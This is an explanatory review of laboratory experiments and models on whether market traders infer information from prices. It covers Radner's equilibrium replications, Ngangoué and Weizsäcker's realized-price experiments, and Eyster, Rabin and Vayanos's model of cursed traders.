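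This time, Radner's equilibrium did not predict prices more accurately than both rivals on any of the three measures. On average, final prices were further from its predictions than from the prices that would result if traders used only their own clues. It had some success elsewhere, such as giving the best prediction of traders' profits when everyone earned the same from the asset. It did no better in sessions where all the traders had experience.

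Corgnet and colleagues calculate that someone who initially gave Radner's equilibrium a 50 percent chance of beating the own-clue prediction should have raised this to 95 percent after the original study and lowered it to 0.2 percent after the replication. But the calculation assumes that any real advantage is as large as the original study suggested. Twenty sessions could fail to detect a smaller one, so 0.2 percent understates the chance that the equilibrium has any advantage.

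They then tested a kind of market that Plott and Sunder had not, with a security for each state and the same payoffs for everyone. In all eight sessions, with 96 new subjects, final prices were closer to Radner's equilibrium than to the prediction of either rival model.

| Payoffs | One security | A security for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Different for different traders | Failed in 1983 | Worked in 1983, failed in 2020 |
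| The same for everyone | Worked in 1983, failed in 2020 | Worked in 2020 |

Traders in these sessions still needed practice. In one set of four sessions, a security paid 525 in state Z and nothing otherwise. Its average price was 230 the first time the state was Z and 510 the last time. When the state was not Z, its average price fell from 224 in the second round to 65 in the thirteenth. Results also varied widely between sessions. Final prices differed from equilibrium by an average of 0.4 in the best session and 108 in the worst.

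The combination probably works because identical payoffs let a trader know that a high bid reflects information and not an unusual payoff, and a separate security for each state lets her see which state the bid is about. With a single security, traders who use only their own clues produce the same price, 365, in both Y and Z.

Markets for betting on elections and other events usually have both features, which may help explain their good record. But Corgnet and colleagues warn that the original results also looked convincing, and ask for an independent replication of theirs. They cite eight other studies, three of them partly their own, that found substantial mispricing when everyone earned the same from a single security. Based on their results, Radner's equilibrium describes prices well in fewer kinds of markets than economists had inferred from the original experiment. In the other markets,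 traders again seem to have failed to make the necessary inferences, since an equilibrium existed and they had many rounds to find it.

### Prices people can see and prices they have to imagine

Traders in these auctions had to work out what prices meant while they traded. In *Learning from Unrealized versus Realized Prices*, Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2018) made this easier by telling people exactly how the experiment set the price.

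In one experiment, an asset is worth either 40 or 220, with equal probability. Two traders each get a signal between 0 and 1, and high signals are more likely if the asset is worth 220. A trader who knows only their own signal, s, should value the asset at 40 + 180s. The first trader buys or sells one unit at a random price. The second trader's price is halfway between that price and 220 if he buys, or halfway between that price and 40 if he sells. She knows this rule and must also buy or sell one unit.

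Suppose the first trader faces a price of 130. The second trader's price will be 175 if he buys or 85 if he sells, and her signal is 0.6. On her signal alone, the asset is worth 148, so she would sell at 175. But the price is 175 only if he bought, which suggests that his signal was good too. If he traded sensibly, the asset is worth about 187 on average, and she should buy.

In one version of the experiment, the second trader sees her price before she chooses. In the other, she places an order that covers both possible prices. Her options and payoffs are the same in both, so a rational trader would make the same choices. Each version had 72 students, half of them second traders, and lasted twenty rounds.

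Ngangoué and Weizsäcker looked at cases where a naive trader, who ignores the information in the price, would choose differently from one who responds optimally to how the first traders actually behaved. Second traders made the naive choice 38 percent of the time when they had not yet seen the price, and 19 percent when they had. The second traders did not improve over the twenty rounds.

Further versions of the experiment tested possible explanations.

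| Version | Naive choices, price not yet seen | Naive choices, price seen |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 38% | 19% |
| Second trader's own signal is much weaker | 44% | 22% |
| An automatic rule replaces the first trader | 45% | 18% |
| Second trader considers only one possible price | 28% | – |

People with weak signals had more to gain from the price, but they neglected it at least as often as people with strong signals, so confidence in their own signals does not seem to be the reason. The difficulty remained when there was no first trader, so it did not come from having to guess how another person behaves. People did better when they considered one possible price instead of two. They still seemed to do worse than when they had seen the price, although the evidence for this difference is weaker.

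Because these traders dealt with the experimenters at prices that followed a known rule, they did not need to coordinate their expectations with anyone, and all their mistakes were errors of inference.

People did well here when they could see the price, as traders in Radner's equilibrium can. They found it hardest to reason about prices that had not yet occurred, but demand schedules and Reny and Perry's double auction both require this.

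In Corgnet and colleagues' replication, traders could watch every trade, but nobody told them how prices depended on the clues, and seeing the price was not enough. Together, the two experiments suggest that most people can use something like a forecast function if they are given one and can see the price, but often fail to work one out themselves.

### A model of traders who neglect prices

In *Financial markets where traders neglect the informational content of prices*, Eyster, Rabin and Vayanos (2019) model "cursed" traders, who do not fully appreciate what a price conveys about other people's information. A completely cursed trader uses her own signal correctly but treats the price only as what she has to pay.

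In an example of Grossman's market, three traders receive signals of 9, 11 and 13. In Radner's equilibrium, the price is 10.5 and each trader holds one unit. Completely cursed traders estimate the payoff at 9.5, 10.5 and 11.5, each with a variance of 1/2. The market then clears at a price of 10, and the traders want to hold −1, 1 and 3 units. If each starts with one unit, the trader with the lowest signal sells two units to the trader with the highest.

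The price also responds less to the traders' signals than it does in Radner's equilibrium. If all three signals rise by 1, the price rises by 0.5 instead of 0.75. In Eyster and colleagues' model, prices also depend too little on private signals and too much on public information.

Someone who understood the mistake could profit from it. An outsider who saw the price of 10 could work out that the average signal was 11 and the expected payoff was 10.75, and would want to buy three units. A mix of rational and cursed traders can therefore trade even more than cursed traders alone. The rational traders buy after the price rises and sell after it falls, because it has not moved far enough.

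This model differs most clearly from Radner's equilibrium in its prediction of how much each person trades as the market grows. In the example, a completely cursed trader trades an amount equal to the difference between her own signal and the average signal. The average amount per person is 0.56 units in a market of two and approaches 0.80 in a very large one. In Radner's equilibrium, nobody in this market trades. Traders who learn from prices but are overconfident about their own signals do trade, though Eyster and colleagues find that under natural forms of overconfidence the amount per person shrinks towards zero in large markets.

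Heavy trading in a large real market does not show whether trading per person grows with the size of the market, because people may also trade to reduce risk or raise cash. A laboratory test could rule out those motives and vary the number of traders. Corgnet and colleagues used twelve traders in every session, so their data cannot answer the question either.

Their price data give the model some support, because the own-clue prediction is what completely cursed traders would produce. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker's results also support it when people had not yet seen the price. On average, second traders' orders were then indistinguishable from those of first traders, whose price contained no information. When second traders could see the price, their choices clearly differed from those of completely cursed traders. How cursed people are therefore depends partly on the rules of the market, and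 a model that treats it as a fixed trait will mispredict some markets.

### Learning from what other people do

Experiments on learning from actions have similar results. Ngangoué and Weizsäcker describe a voting experiment that Esponda and Vespa published in 2014. A vote changes the result only when the other votes are evenly split, and that split may itself indicate which option is better. Most people missed this when everyone voted at once, but drew the right inference when they could see the other votes first.

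In a 1996 study by Levin and others, people overbid much less in auctions with open, rising bids than in sealed-bid auctions. Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) found that buyers traded more rationally when they faced a take-it-or-leave-it price than when they had to bid at the same time as the seller. In all three experiments, an equilibrium existed and people had trouble with inference.

These results support Koh's claim that players take account of actions they can see. They do not test whether an outcome is stable, because a voter cannot take back a vote after seeing the final count, and a buyer cannot reopen a deal. Plott and Sunder's auctions come closer to testing this, since a trader who regretted a purchase could resell the asset before the round ended. Even so, traders with a single security and differing payoffs achieved less than half of the possible gains on average. But each round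 lasted only minutes before the state changed, whereas Koh's argument is about choices that persist for years.
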